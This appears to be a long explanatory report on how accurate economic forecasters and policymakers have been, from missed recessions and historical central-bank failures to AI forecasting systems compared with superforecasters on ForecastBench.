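Part of the explanation is that most forecasts are a single number. If recessions occur in 12 percent of years, growth is the most likely outcome in almost any year, even when an economist has raised the chance of a recession to 35 percent. But that economist should still lower the growth forecast. If output grows by 3 percent in a normal year and shrinks by 3 percent in a recession, raising the chance of recession from 12 to 35 percent lowers expected growth by about 1.4 percentage points.

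In April of the year before a recession, the forecasts of An and colleagues' panels were close to those for any other year, so the panels had noticed nothing unusual. By October they had cut their forecasts by about one point, which shows that they saw the risk rising, but the forecasts were still almost five points too high on average.

Some of that gap is unavoidable. An and colleagues picked out these years because output fell, and even an ideal forecaster will look too optimistic in the worst years and too pessimistic in the best ones. A fairer test of competence looks at how forecasters change their minds. If a forecast already uses all the available news, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that forecasters fail this test because they absorb surprises too slowly. An and colleagues checked with an equation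 that in its simplest form is:

later revision = α + β × earlier revision

The earlier revision is the change in the forecast from October to April, and the later revision is the change from April to the next October. β is the share of the earlier revision that typically recurs in the later one, and it should be zero if forecasters make predictable changes at once. β was 0.35 for consensus forecasts and 0.21 for the IMF. When the consensus panel had cut its forecast by one point between October and April, it typically cut it by about another third of a point by the next October, which it could have done in April.

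Slow revision is a defect, but it probably explains only a small part of the missed recessions. In recession years β was close to zero, because forecasters made much larger cuts once the bad news arrived. The average forecast can also move slowly even when individual forecasters behave sensibly, because they learn the news at different times.

Incentives may matter too. An economist who alone predicts a recession and is wrong may lose clients or standing, while one who misses a recession along with everybody else loses little. This encourages *herding*, which means staying close to other people's forecasts regardless of one's own view. The errors of the IMF and the private panels had a correlation above 0.9. Herding would produce such a correlation, but so would economists independently using the same data and similar models. Official forecasters, who don't depend on private clients, did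 not have better foresight. In August 1990, a month into a US recession, the Fed's chair, Alan Greenspan, told colleagues that people who thought one had begun were almost certainly wrong, according to VoxEU.

Booms offer a partial test of the incentive theory. If forecasters were mainly afraid of raising a false alarm, they should have no trouble predicting unusually fast growth. An and colleagues found that forecasters missed booms too, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. This suggests that forecasters' models and data do not let them predict large swings in either direction. The finding counts against fear of predicting bad news as the explanation, but not against herding, since a forecaster who stays close to the crowd will miss both booms and recessions. An and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter.

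### Shocks that nobody could foresee, and warnings that work

Economists have two good excuses. One is that some recessions begin with an event no economist could have predicted. No forecaster in April 2019 could reasonably have included a pandemic. But when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis, the pattern was much the same. This excuse also applies only to forecasts made before the event. In April of the recession year, the panels still expected growth in 69 of the 153 cases, and in October they expected it in 35. Late or poor data may explain some of these errors, but by October an unforeseeable event would usually have happened already.

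The other excuse is that a warning can look wrong because policymakers acted on it. Sumner compares economists to structural engineers, whose job is to prevent bridges from collapsing, not to predict when they will. If the Fed sees a recession coming, it will usually try to prevent it, so the recessions that happen are mostly ones it didn't foresee. A list of missed recessions understates how much forecasters know because it leaves out those that forecasts helped avert.

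Governments could make a recession forecast wrong by acting to avert the recession, but there is little evidence that this happened often. If it had, there would be many false alarms. Of the 1,153 years without a recession, only 8 had been forecast as recessions in April of the year before. Economists may instead expect the government to act and so forecast growth from the start, but then published forecasts couldn't be used to test whether government action averted a recession.

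This explanation does not fit 2023 well either. The Fed kept raising its rate until July of that year to reduce inflation, when heading off a recession would have meant cutting it. It also explains little about recessions that last into a second year, because by then everyone can see the recession and governments have every reason to end it. Forecasters usually expected governments to succeed, but in about a third of cases they did not.

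### Most experts do poorly, and a few do well

Averaging a panel's forecasts hides any differences in skill between its members. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied individual forecasters for about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. They typically gave probabilities for three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth staying about the same, speeding up or slowing down.

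The average expert was roughly as accurate as someone who gave all three answers the same probability. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better. Experts were also hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read people from other fields, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions about events several years away. Experts who drew on many ideas and often doubted themselves did consistently better than those who explained everything with one big theory, but even they were less accurate than the best statistical models.

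Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later studied whether the best forecasters were skilled or lucky. Their team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers for a four-year forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. The questions covered politics, conflict and economics, and most had an answer within a year. After the first year, the team selected the most accurate 2 percent, about 60 people, and called them *superforecasters*.

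The superforecasters' lead grew on the second year's new questions, and about 70 percent of them kept that status from one year to the next. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other volunteers predicting 100 days ahead.

Personal skill explains only part of this advantage. The team also put the superforecasters in groups with one another, and their new status probably made them work harder. Still, the result is strong evidence that forecasting ability exists and that keeping score can identify it. Governments instead choose central bankers for their qualifications and experience, which Tetlock's first study suggests are a poor guide to accuracy. Few of the superforecasters were professional economists. The tournament could not properly test whether superforecasters would have foreseen the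 recessions that the panels missed, because four years of short-term questions include few turning points in any economy.

### Judgement against formulas

The success of Tetlock's simple rules is consistent with much older research. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which professionals and a formula both predicted the same thing, such as whether a student would complete a course or a prisoner would reoffend. The formula typically combined a few facts using fixed weights. In almost every study, it did at least as well as the professionals, who often had more information.

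William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a statistical summary of 136 studies of medical and psychological predictions. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the professionals did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equal in the rest. The professionals' experience made little difference.

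A formula's main advantage is that it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, whereas a person's answer can change with mood, fatigue or the previous case. People also tend to give too much weight to vivid details.

Defenders of human judgement correctly reply that a person can notice an exceptional fact that the formula leaves out. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A formula may predict correctly that a certain professor goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will make a better prediction for tonight. This justifies overruling the formula only if people can tell which facts are exceptional. When an expert and a formula disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so overruling the formula improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of those cases. Grove and colleagues found that professionals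 did relatively worse when they had information from interviews, which is where one would expect to find exceptional facts. The professionals apparently often treated facts as exceptional when they were not.

Exceptional facts matter more in economic policy than in a clinic. A hospital can fit its formula to thousands of similar patients, but a country has perhaps one recession in a decade, and its economy changes between them. The pandemic was an exceptional fact that any finance minister could recognise. Formulas have also failed badly in this field, as Bloomberg's did in 2022. Simple rules beat Tetlock's experts, but a rule that assumes the recent trend will continue, though right in most years, can never predict when growth will turn into recession.

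## What do failed economic policies show about human decision-makers?

A bad forecast does harm only when somebody acts on it, and many bad decisions have other causes. Officials may misunderstand how the economy responds to their policies. They may give in to political pressure or have conflicting aims, such as low inflation and low unemployment. They may also carry out policy poorly, by failing to use powers they have or by miscalculating. A better forecaster can correct a bad forecast and may expose a misunderstanding of the economy, but cannot remove political pressure or decide how much unemployment to accept.

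Investigators and historians have studied the five failures below closely enough to show why they happened. But these cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often officials fail.

### The Federal Reserve, 1930–1933

Congress created the Fed in 1913 largely to stop banking panics, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and even sound banks can run out of cash. The Fed handled the start of the Depression well. The historian Elmus Wicker credits quick action by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the system's twelve regional banks, with preventing a banking panic after the stock market crash of October 1929. A year later people expected a rapid recovery, according to Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics of 1930-31*. But in November 1930, banks began to fail in clusters. Nearly 16,000 of the country's roughly 24,000 commercial banks had not joined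 the Fed and could not borrow from it directly.

George Harrison, the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had already urged the Federal Reserve System to buy government bonds, which would have put cash into the banks, but most of the other regional Reserve banks resisted. Engemann's *Banking Panics of 1931-33* recounts that the panics were regional until autumn 1931, when they spread across the country. On 21 September, Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold. Foreigners feared that the United States would follow and began withdrawing their gold. To keep it in the country, the New York Fed raised its lending rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent in October, in the middle of a panic. Macmillan's *Historical Banking Crises* counts 827 bank failures in September and October 1931 alone. Nearly 10,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, according to Time's *A Brief History of the Federal Reserve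 Bank*. By 1933, the money supply had shrunk by about a third and a quarter of workers had no job.

In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Fed for letting the money supply collapse. Many officials wrongly took low interest rates as a sign that credit was already easy. Prices fell by about 9 percent in 1931, so a business that borrowed at 4 percent for that year had to repay about 14 percent more, measured in goods, than it had borrowed (1.04 / 0.91 ≈ 1.14).

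Barry Eichengreen, in *Golden Fetters* (1992), puts more weight on conflicting aims, because a country on the gold standard could not freely create money to save its banks. The Fed partly tested this in the spring of 1932, when it bought about $1 billion of bonds under pressure from Congress. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Christina Romer (2006) found no sign that investors expected the dollar to be devalued against gold, which suggests that the Fed had more freedom than it used. *Financial History* (2023) judges the Fed less harshly than Friedman and Schwartz do, saying that it deepened the Depression by failing to act as banks collapsed but did not cause it.

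An accurate forecast in 1930 might have won the argument for Harrison. But in October 1931 the Fed tightened credit even though anyone could see, without a forecast, that banks were failing.

### The inflation of the 1970s

US inflation began to climb in the mid-1960s and passed 14 percent in 1980, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Great Inflation*. Officials could see it in the monthly figures, but for most of the period they kept interest rates too low to stop it. When they did raise rates, they tended to retreat once unemployment rose. *Falling Behind the Curve* (Levin and Taylor, 2008) uses surveys and market prices to trace long-run inflation expectations, which rose markedly from 1965 to 1969, stayed high but stable until the mid-1970s, and then worsened quickly from 1977 to 1980.

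One explanation is that the Fed misjudged the current state of the economy. *Political Constraints on Monetary Policy During the Great Inflation* summarises the work of Athanasios Orphanides, who found that staff economists set their estimate of the lowest sustainable unemployment rate too low and therefore overestimated the economy's unused capacity. The Taylor rule shows why this matters. In its usual form it is:

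i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the percentage by which output exceeds the economy's potential. If inflation is 6 percent and output is at its potential, the rule gives a rate of 10 percent. If the staff wrongly believe that output is 6 percent below potential, the rule gives 7 percent, only a point above inflation. Orphanides calculated that the rule, with the estimates available at the time, would have produced roughly the rates the Fed set.

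Other economists blame a wrong model of inflation. Many officials thought unions and large companies were pushing up prices and that high interest rates would do little about it. In a December 1970 speech, Arthur Burns, who chaired the Fed from 1970 to 1978, proposed a board to review wages and prices. Hughes defends Burns in *Rethinking Arthur Burns, the “Worst” Fed Chair in History* and thinks Burns's ideas could still help fight inflation.

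The Fed was also under political pressure. Meltzer (2006), in *From Inflation to More Inflation*, writes that for President Johnson's chief economic adviser, "coordination" meant that the administration chose the budget and the Fed financed the deficit to keep interest rates from rising. Burns had worked in Nixon's White House, and Nixon's recordings show the president pressing him for easier money before the 1972 election. In a 1979 lecture, Burns said that the Fed had had the power to stop the inflation but that the political climate had kept it from doing so. His account is self-serving, since it presents him as constrained rather than mistaken, but it fits the Fed's repeated retreats.

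With better estimates of unused capacity, the Fed would probably have set higher interest rates in the early 1970s. By 1979 inflation was in double digits, and the main obstacle to stopping it was the Fed's unwillingness to accept the unemployment that would result.

### Bank supervision before 2008

In the early 2000s US lenders gave mortgages to many people who had little chance of repaying them. Banks bundled the loans into securities and sold them around the world. A 1994 law allowed the Fed to ban abusive mortgage lending, but the Fed made little use of this power until July 2008, after the market had collapsed. Unemployment reached 10 percent, and by early 2011 US households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth.

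The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis, concluded that it was avoidable. HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reports that the commission singled out the Fed as the one body with the power to set proper lending standards. The commission also found that firms bought mortgage securities without examining them, or left that to credit rating agencies. KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011) reports its finding that the crisis came from "human action and inaction", not from "computer models gone haywire". This contrast is too simple, because people had chosen to trust rating agencies' models that badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail together.

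The commission interviewed more than 700 witnesses and still split along party lines, with its six Democrats endorsing the report and its four Republicans dissenting. Three of the Republicans called the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis "too simplistic" and listed ten causes of their own, according to RTTNews. They emphasized that countries with different regulations also had crises. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed the government's support for the housing market, including the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Financial crisis panel finds many at fault*.

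CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011) reports that the commission's majority said officials had ignored or discounted clear warning signs. Hindsight makes such signs look clearer than they were. A trusted forecast of a nationwide fall in house prices would have given supervisors a strong reason to act, but they would still have had to confront lenders and politicians who were benefiting from the boom. Supervisors also don't need a house-price forecast to see that a lender is not checking its borrowers' incomes.

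### European budget cuts after 2010

The financial crisis left European governments with large deficits, and by the spring of 2010 investors would no longer lend to Greece at rates it could afford. Governments across the continent cut spending and raised taxes. The damage this does depends on the *fiscal multiplier*, the amount by which output falls for each euro of cuts or tax rises. Forecasters had typically assumed a multiplier of about 0.5.

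Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, tested that assumption. Both worked at the IMF, where Olivier Blanchard was chief economist. If forecasters had used the right multiplier, they would already have allowed for the effect of planned cuts, so the size of a country's cuts should not predict the error in its growth forecast. The test used this equation for 26 European economies:

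growth error = α + β × planned cuts

The growth error is actual minus forecast growth for 2010–11, and planned cuts are measured as a percentage of GDP. β, the slope relating the error to planned cuts, would have been zero if the forecasts had correctly accounted for the cuts. It was about −1.1, so each additional 1% of GDP in planned cuts was associated with growth about 1.1 percentage points lower relative to forecast. This suggests a true multiplier of around 1.5.

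An error of that size can reverse the effect of the policy. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and a debt of 100. It cuts spending by 1, and it loses 0.4 in tax revenue for every 1 that output falls. With a multiplier of 0.5, GDP falls to 99.5 and debt to 99.2, so debt falls to 99.7 percent of GDP. With a multiplier of 1.5, GDP falls to 98.5 and debt to only 99.6, so debt rises to 101.1 percent of GDP. In the second case, cuts meant to reduce the debt burden increase it, at least in the first year.

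Other economists have questioned the result. Research at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, suggests that it depends on including Greece, according to VoxEU's *Update Blanchard's and Leigh's estimates Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*. The Dutch government's forecasting agency, CPB, repeated the exercise in *Update Blanchard and Leigh estimates Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* and found signs of high multipliers in 2009 but much weaker evidence for 2012–13. Blanchard and Leigh had also found a weaker relationship in later years, perhaps because forecasters were learning. It is therefore uncertain how much the cuts reduced output. Greek output fell by about a quarter, but Greece also had a banking crisis and had lost access to loans.

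Politicians who favoured spending cuts often cited *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), in which Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year when public debt was above 90 percent of GDP. The British finance minister, George Osborne, and the European Commission's top economic official, Olli Rehn, both cited it, according to LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce the figure. One of his professors, Robert Pollin, at first assumed that Herndon had to be wrong because Reinhart and Rogoff were so eminent, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon then obtained their spreadsheet, and *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth* (2013), by Herndon, Ash and Pollin, reported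 that these economies had in fact grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year.

The famous spreadsheet error left out five countries but accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the gap. The New Statesman's *Reinhart and Rogoff* calls it the least important of the three problems. The others were missing data for some years and an odd way of averaging. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, however many years it had debt above 90 percent. New Zealand had one such year in the sample, when output fell by 7.6 percent, and Britain had 19, with average growth of 2.4 percent. For these two countries alone, their method gives average growth of −2.6 percent, while weighting each year equally gives 1.9 percent.

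Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but defended their averaging method, and said they had claimed only an association between debt and slow growth. Even in the corrected figures, growth was lower when debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP, though slow growth can itself raise that ratio.

Governments that could still borrow cheaply, such as Britain's, might have cut more slowly if they had understood the multiplier better. Greece had much less choice. A correct spreadsheet would probably have changed little, because governments had reasons to cut before they read the paper.

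### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4 percent at the end of that year and then return towards 2 percent. The Bank kept its interest rate at 0.1 percent until December 2021. In the last quarter of 2022 inflation was 10.8 percent, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. British consumer prices rose by about 18 percent in the two years to June 2023, faster than most people's pay.

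The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's record with those of other central banks and private forecasters. The table gives their typical errors in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared error. Each central bank forecast inflation in its own economy one year ahead.

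| Forecaster | 2015–19 | April 2021 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 |
| Consensus forecast for Britain | 0.62 | 4.67 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 |
| Sweden | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 3.63 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 |

Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors were "probably inevitable". He added that, in hindsight, all the central banks he studied were relatively slow to raise rates, though New Zealand, Norway and Britain raised them before the others.

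The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) finds that putting the actual path of energy prices into the August 2021 forecast explains about 4 points of the 8.2-point error. Prices of other traded goods explain another 1 to 3 points, depending on how quickly firms passed on their costs. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026) compares blaming the Bank for these errors to grading homework with the wrong answer key. He sits on the Bank's rate-setting committee, so he has an interest in defending it, but nobody else had a reliable forecast of the war in Ukraine and its effect on gas prices either.

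The Bank's later forecast errors are harder to excuse. It estimates that inflation in 2022–25 was on average 1.9 percentage points above its one-year-ahead forecasts and 3.9 points above its two-year-ahead forecasts. The Economics Observatory, in *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, blames too much faith in "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep believing in the 2 percent target whatever happened. The Bank's staff applied Blanchard and Leigh's method to their own forecasts and found that they may have underestimated how strongly wages feed into prices. They call this finding indicative because the results change with the period studied.

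Bernanke also found poor execution. Some of the software was out of date, and staff had to move results between models by hand. They began each forecast by making small adjustments to the previous one, which may help explain why official forecasts change too slowly. In February 2021 they assumed that the government's furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, would end on schedule, because by convention the Bank's forecast followed only announced policy. Almost everyone expected the government to extend the scheme, and it soon did, so the unemployment forecast was too high.

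Critics wanted a harsher verdict on the Bank of England. Hendry and Muellbauer wrote in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting* (2024) that the report's diplomatic language exposed "deep-seated failings". A House of Lords committee suggested that the Bank's staff and policymakers thought too much alike. The Bank denied that it had been too slow, according to Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation 'Errors'*.

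No forecaster could have predicted energy prices perfectly, although doing so would surely have led to earlier rate rises. A better model of wages and expectations was achievable and could have justified a faster response in 2022. Even then, the committee would have had to choose between its aims. Higher interest rates do not increase the supply of gas, so they could have offset the rise in energy prices only by holding down other prices and pay, which would have reduced employment.

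| Failure | What officials did | Main causes | Would a better forecast have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking panics, 1930–33 | Let banks fail and raised rates in 1931 | Wrong model, conflicting aims | Perhaps in 1930, not in 1931 |
| Inflation of the 1970s | Kept rates too low and retreated when unemployment rose | Misjudged capacity, wrong model, political pressure | Partly, in the early years |
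| Bank supervision before 2008 | Left reckless lending alone | Wrong model, political pressure, poor execution | Only if supervisors had been willing to act on it |
| European cuts after 2010 | Cut budgets quickly in a weak economy | Wrong model, pressure from lenders | In countries that could still borrow |
| Inflation of 2021–22 | Raised rates late | Bad forecast, wrong model, conflicting aims | Yes, but much of it was unforeseeable |

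### When policy worked

Paul Volcker became chair of the Fed in August 1979 and let interest rates rise to nearly 20 percent. Inflation fell below 5 percent by the mid-1980s. The St. Louis Fed's *The Great Inflation* (2012) describes the harm along the way, including two recessions, unemployment above 10 percent, and almost 25,000 business failures in 1982. Volcker had no great advantage over Burns in forecasting, but he was willing to accept far more unemployment to bring inflation down, which amounts to choosing a smaller λ in the loss formula. Critics think a slower approach would have put fewer people out of work. It might also have failed, since by 1979 the public had seen the Fed give up several times.

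In 2008 and 2009 the Fed cut its interest rate almost to zero and lent heavily to financial firms, while Congress authorised $700 billion to support the financial system. Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi (2010) estimated that without the US government's full response, output in 2010 would have been about 11.5 percent lower, with 8.5 million fewer jobs. Their estimate came from a model of the economy, and no one can check it against what would have happened. The economist John Taylor argued that erratic intervention made the panic worse. The government had helped to rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, let Lehman Brothers fail in September, and rescued the insurer AIG the next day. Others objected that banks received more help than homeowners.

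Many of the people responsible for the failure were also responsible for the rescue. Fox News' *Financial crisis panel bank meltdown could've been avoided* reports that the commission blamed Bernanke, among others, for the crisis. He also led the emergency response. A person's competence at one task, such as noticing a growing risk, may be a poor guide to their competence at another, such as stopping a panic.

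The response to the pandemic in 2020 succeeded despite terrible forecasts. The Bank of England's forecasts of growth one year ahead were typically off by 13 percentage points in that period. But a furlough scheme pays out more when more jobs are at risk, so the government did not need to predict how many would be. The US recession lasted only two months. However, David Autor and colleagues (2022) estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the money in an $800 billion US programme for small businesses went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs, and several economists blame the size of US government spending for part of the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

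### How institutions learned

Officials in 2008 had better tools than officials in 1931 because legislators had learned from the earlier failure. In a bank run, each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others do, even from a sound bank. Deposit insurance removes that reason by promising to repay depositors if the bank fails. Congress introduced it in the Banking Act of 1933, and only nine insured banks failed in 1934. A 1932 law allowed the Fed to make certain loans outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances", according to Federal Reserve History's *Great Depression*. The Fed used that power in 2008 and 2020.

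A remedy can cause new problems. Deposit insurance helps prevent bank runs, but it also gives depositors little reason to care whether their bank is reckless. In the 1980s many US savings banks gambled with insured deposits, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

The inflation of the 1970s persuaded many countries to make their central banks more independent. A government that controls interest rates will want to cut them before an election. If firms and workers expect this, they will raise prices and wages in advance, and the country will have higher inflation without more jobs. Britain let its central bank set interest rates from 1997. A former director of the Bank recalls in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate* (2024) that the change was hugely popular within the Bank, though the government kept some powers over the Bank. Alberto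 Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen objected that countries whose financial sectors strongly opposed inflation may have chosen both independence and low inflation. Independence protects officials only from political pressure, so it did not prevent the forecasting errors of 2021.

Institutions can also forget what they have learned. After a review in 2012, the Bank of England began to publish alternative scenarios beside its main forecast. It did so twice in 2015 and then largely stopped until late 2021. Bernanke recommended in 2024 that it use them regularly, and the Bank accepted all twelve of his recommendations. In April 2026, with a conflict in the Middle East pushing up energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The Bank of England's *Monetary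 Policy Report* (2026) shows that a central projection returned in July.

### Would anyone else have done better?

These failures prove that people make expensive mistakes, sometimes even when they have the relevant facts, but not that another decision-maker would have avoided those mistakes.

The Bank of England's staff compared their own forecasts with several alternatives, using only the data available at the time: a simple statistical model that extrapolates from past values, a larger one that tracks several variables together, the Bank's main economic model without human adjustment, and a survey of outside forecasters. None would have outperformed the Bank's forecasts over the past decade. An independent evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), likewise found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. The staff's comparison did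 not include current AI systems, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. But the 8.2-point error is misleading by itself, because the mechanical methods available at the time would not have avoided errors of that kind.

A wrong model can also mislead a machine. The Taylor rule would have repeated the Fed's mistake in the 1970s because its inputs would have come from the same Fed staff. An AI system that learned economics from the books and newspapers of 1930 would have found many defences of the gold standard and few arguments for abandoning it. It might still have questioned those defences, but we cannot assume it would have.

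Execution errors are a more promising case because someone can often check the work without predicting anything. Herndon needed only the original spreadsheet to find that countries had been left out. A program that routinely recalculated published results could have found the omission in 2010, three years earlier. It could also have shown how much the result depended on the averaging method, but politicians would still have had to decide whether to cut spending.

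## How accurate are AI forecasters?

Forecasting systems built on large language models, which the Bank of England's comparison left out, have improved quickly. The best now do about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months. These systems and other kinds of machine learning have a more mixed record on economic data.

### From a question to a probability

A language model can answer a forecasting question in one step, but it usually does better when a program takes it through several. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one such system, made by the company FutureSearch. The blogger asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three more agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 percent.

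Its explanation split the question into three steps. Scientists would have to find treatments that work against more than 200 viruses, the treatments would have to reach the market in time, and enough people would have to use them for a mild illness. If each step had a 40 percent chance and the steps were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. A forecaster who considers only how promising the science looks will give a much higher probability.

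The system then has to find evidence. One built by the company Cassi AI writes its own sub-questions and search queries and discards irrelevant or outdated results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Many systems search again after reading the first results. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one that keeps a probability alongside a written summary of the evidence and updates its view as new evidence comes in.

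Forecasters can weigh evidence about a case more easily if they start from a *base rate*, which is how often similar events have happened before. If a central bank has changed its interest rate at 10 of its last 40 meetings, 25 percent is a sensible first estimate of the chance that it will do so at the next one. A forecaster might then raise or lower that estimate based on the latest inflation figures. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, encourages this habit in the bots it enters in its own tournaments. They must write down how much time is left before the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. Metaculus also tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo.

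Most good systems produce several forecasts, often with models from different companies, and combine them. Some take the median. Cassi's has another model read the reasoning behind each forecast and settle on a number. Many developers then recalibrate the result with a formula that they fit to earlier questions:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. If a is 0 and b is 1.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 78 percent and a forecast of 30 percent becomes 22 percent. This helps a system whose forecasts are too cautious. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports that this kind of correction lowered Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average.

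In a tournament in autumn 2025, the five best systems of this kind scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without the extra steps. The review equates that gain to about nine months of progress in the models. The extra steps also introduce new errors. Some bots have mistaken an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain answer.

### Parity with superforecasters, as of 2024

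The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI forecasters with people. Each round has 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so the models can't have seen them in training. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions*, which come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events.

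In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the actual one if a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equal accuracy when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These systems may be as accurate as the superforecasters, but a p-value of 0.14 could also reflect a real gap that the test had too little data to confirm.

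AI systems had already caught up with the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July, Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which the institute called a first. The institute cautioned that the overall results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than surpassing them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters answered one set of questions once, largely alone. Normally they argue with each other and revise their forecasts, and experiments by the Good Judgment Project found that teams were more accurate than individuals.

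Because the AI systems answered later questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions it subtracts the market's own Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a detailed analysis posted on a forum, gives the figures for the 39 superforecasters:

0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173

A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, and Cassi's system scored −0.0220. The adjustment could still favour one side if the market is easier to beat on some questions. Dominus checked and found that the mix of questions had almost no effect on the superforecasters' score. But no adjustment can show how superforecasters would do in 2026, working in teams and with the latest AI tools.

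Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects further doubts from superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where a machine benefits from quick access to data. The institute also tests new systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually win by luck. A reader commenting on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the comparison instead favours humans, because the human score is the median of a group while the AI score belongs to a single model. That was a good objection to earlier results, but Cassi's system combines several models.

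The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until it publishes the results, "parity" means matching the accuracy of superforecasters who worked mostly alone in 2024.

### Can the systems beat the market?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of about 36 percent. ForecastBench gives forecasters this price for each market question. A system could score well by copying the price, and some systems seem to do nearly that. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

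Dominus tested all 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, that had enough settled market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the lucky results that so many tests can produce. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

The post is too harsh in describing the 442 as worse than the price they were shown. ForecastBench shows a price from ten days before the deadline but scores forecasts against the price on the deadline, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084). About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard score better than someone who copied the older price, though some of them were probably lucky. The newer price is a fair standard for systems that could have looked it up. AI systems therefore rarely beat the latest market price, but it is inaccurate to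 say that they rarely beat the price they are shown.

Much of the simpler systems' accuracy still came from the older price. The institute runs its own basic models with and without it. On a scale where answering 50 percent every time scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters also had the price, and one wrote that 36 percent seemed about right.

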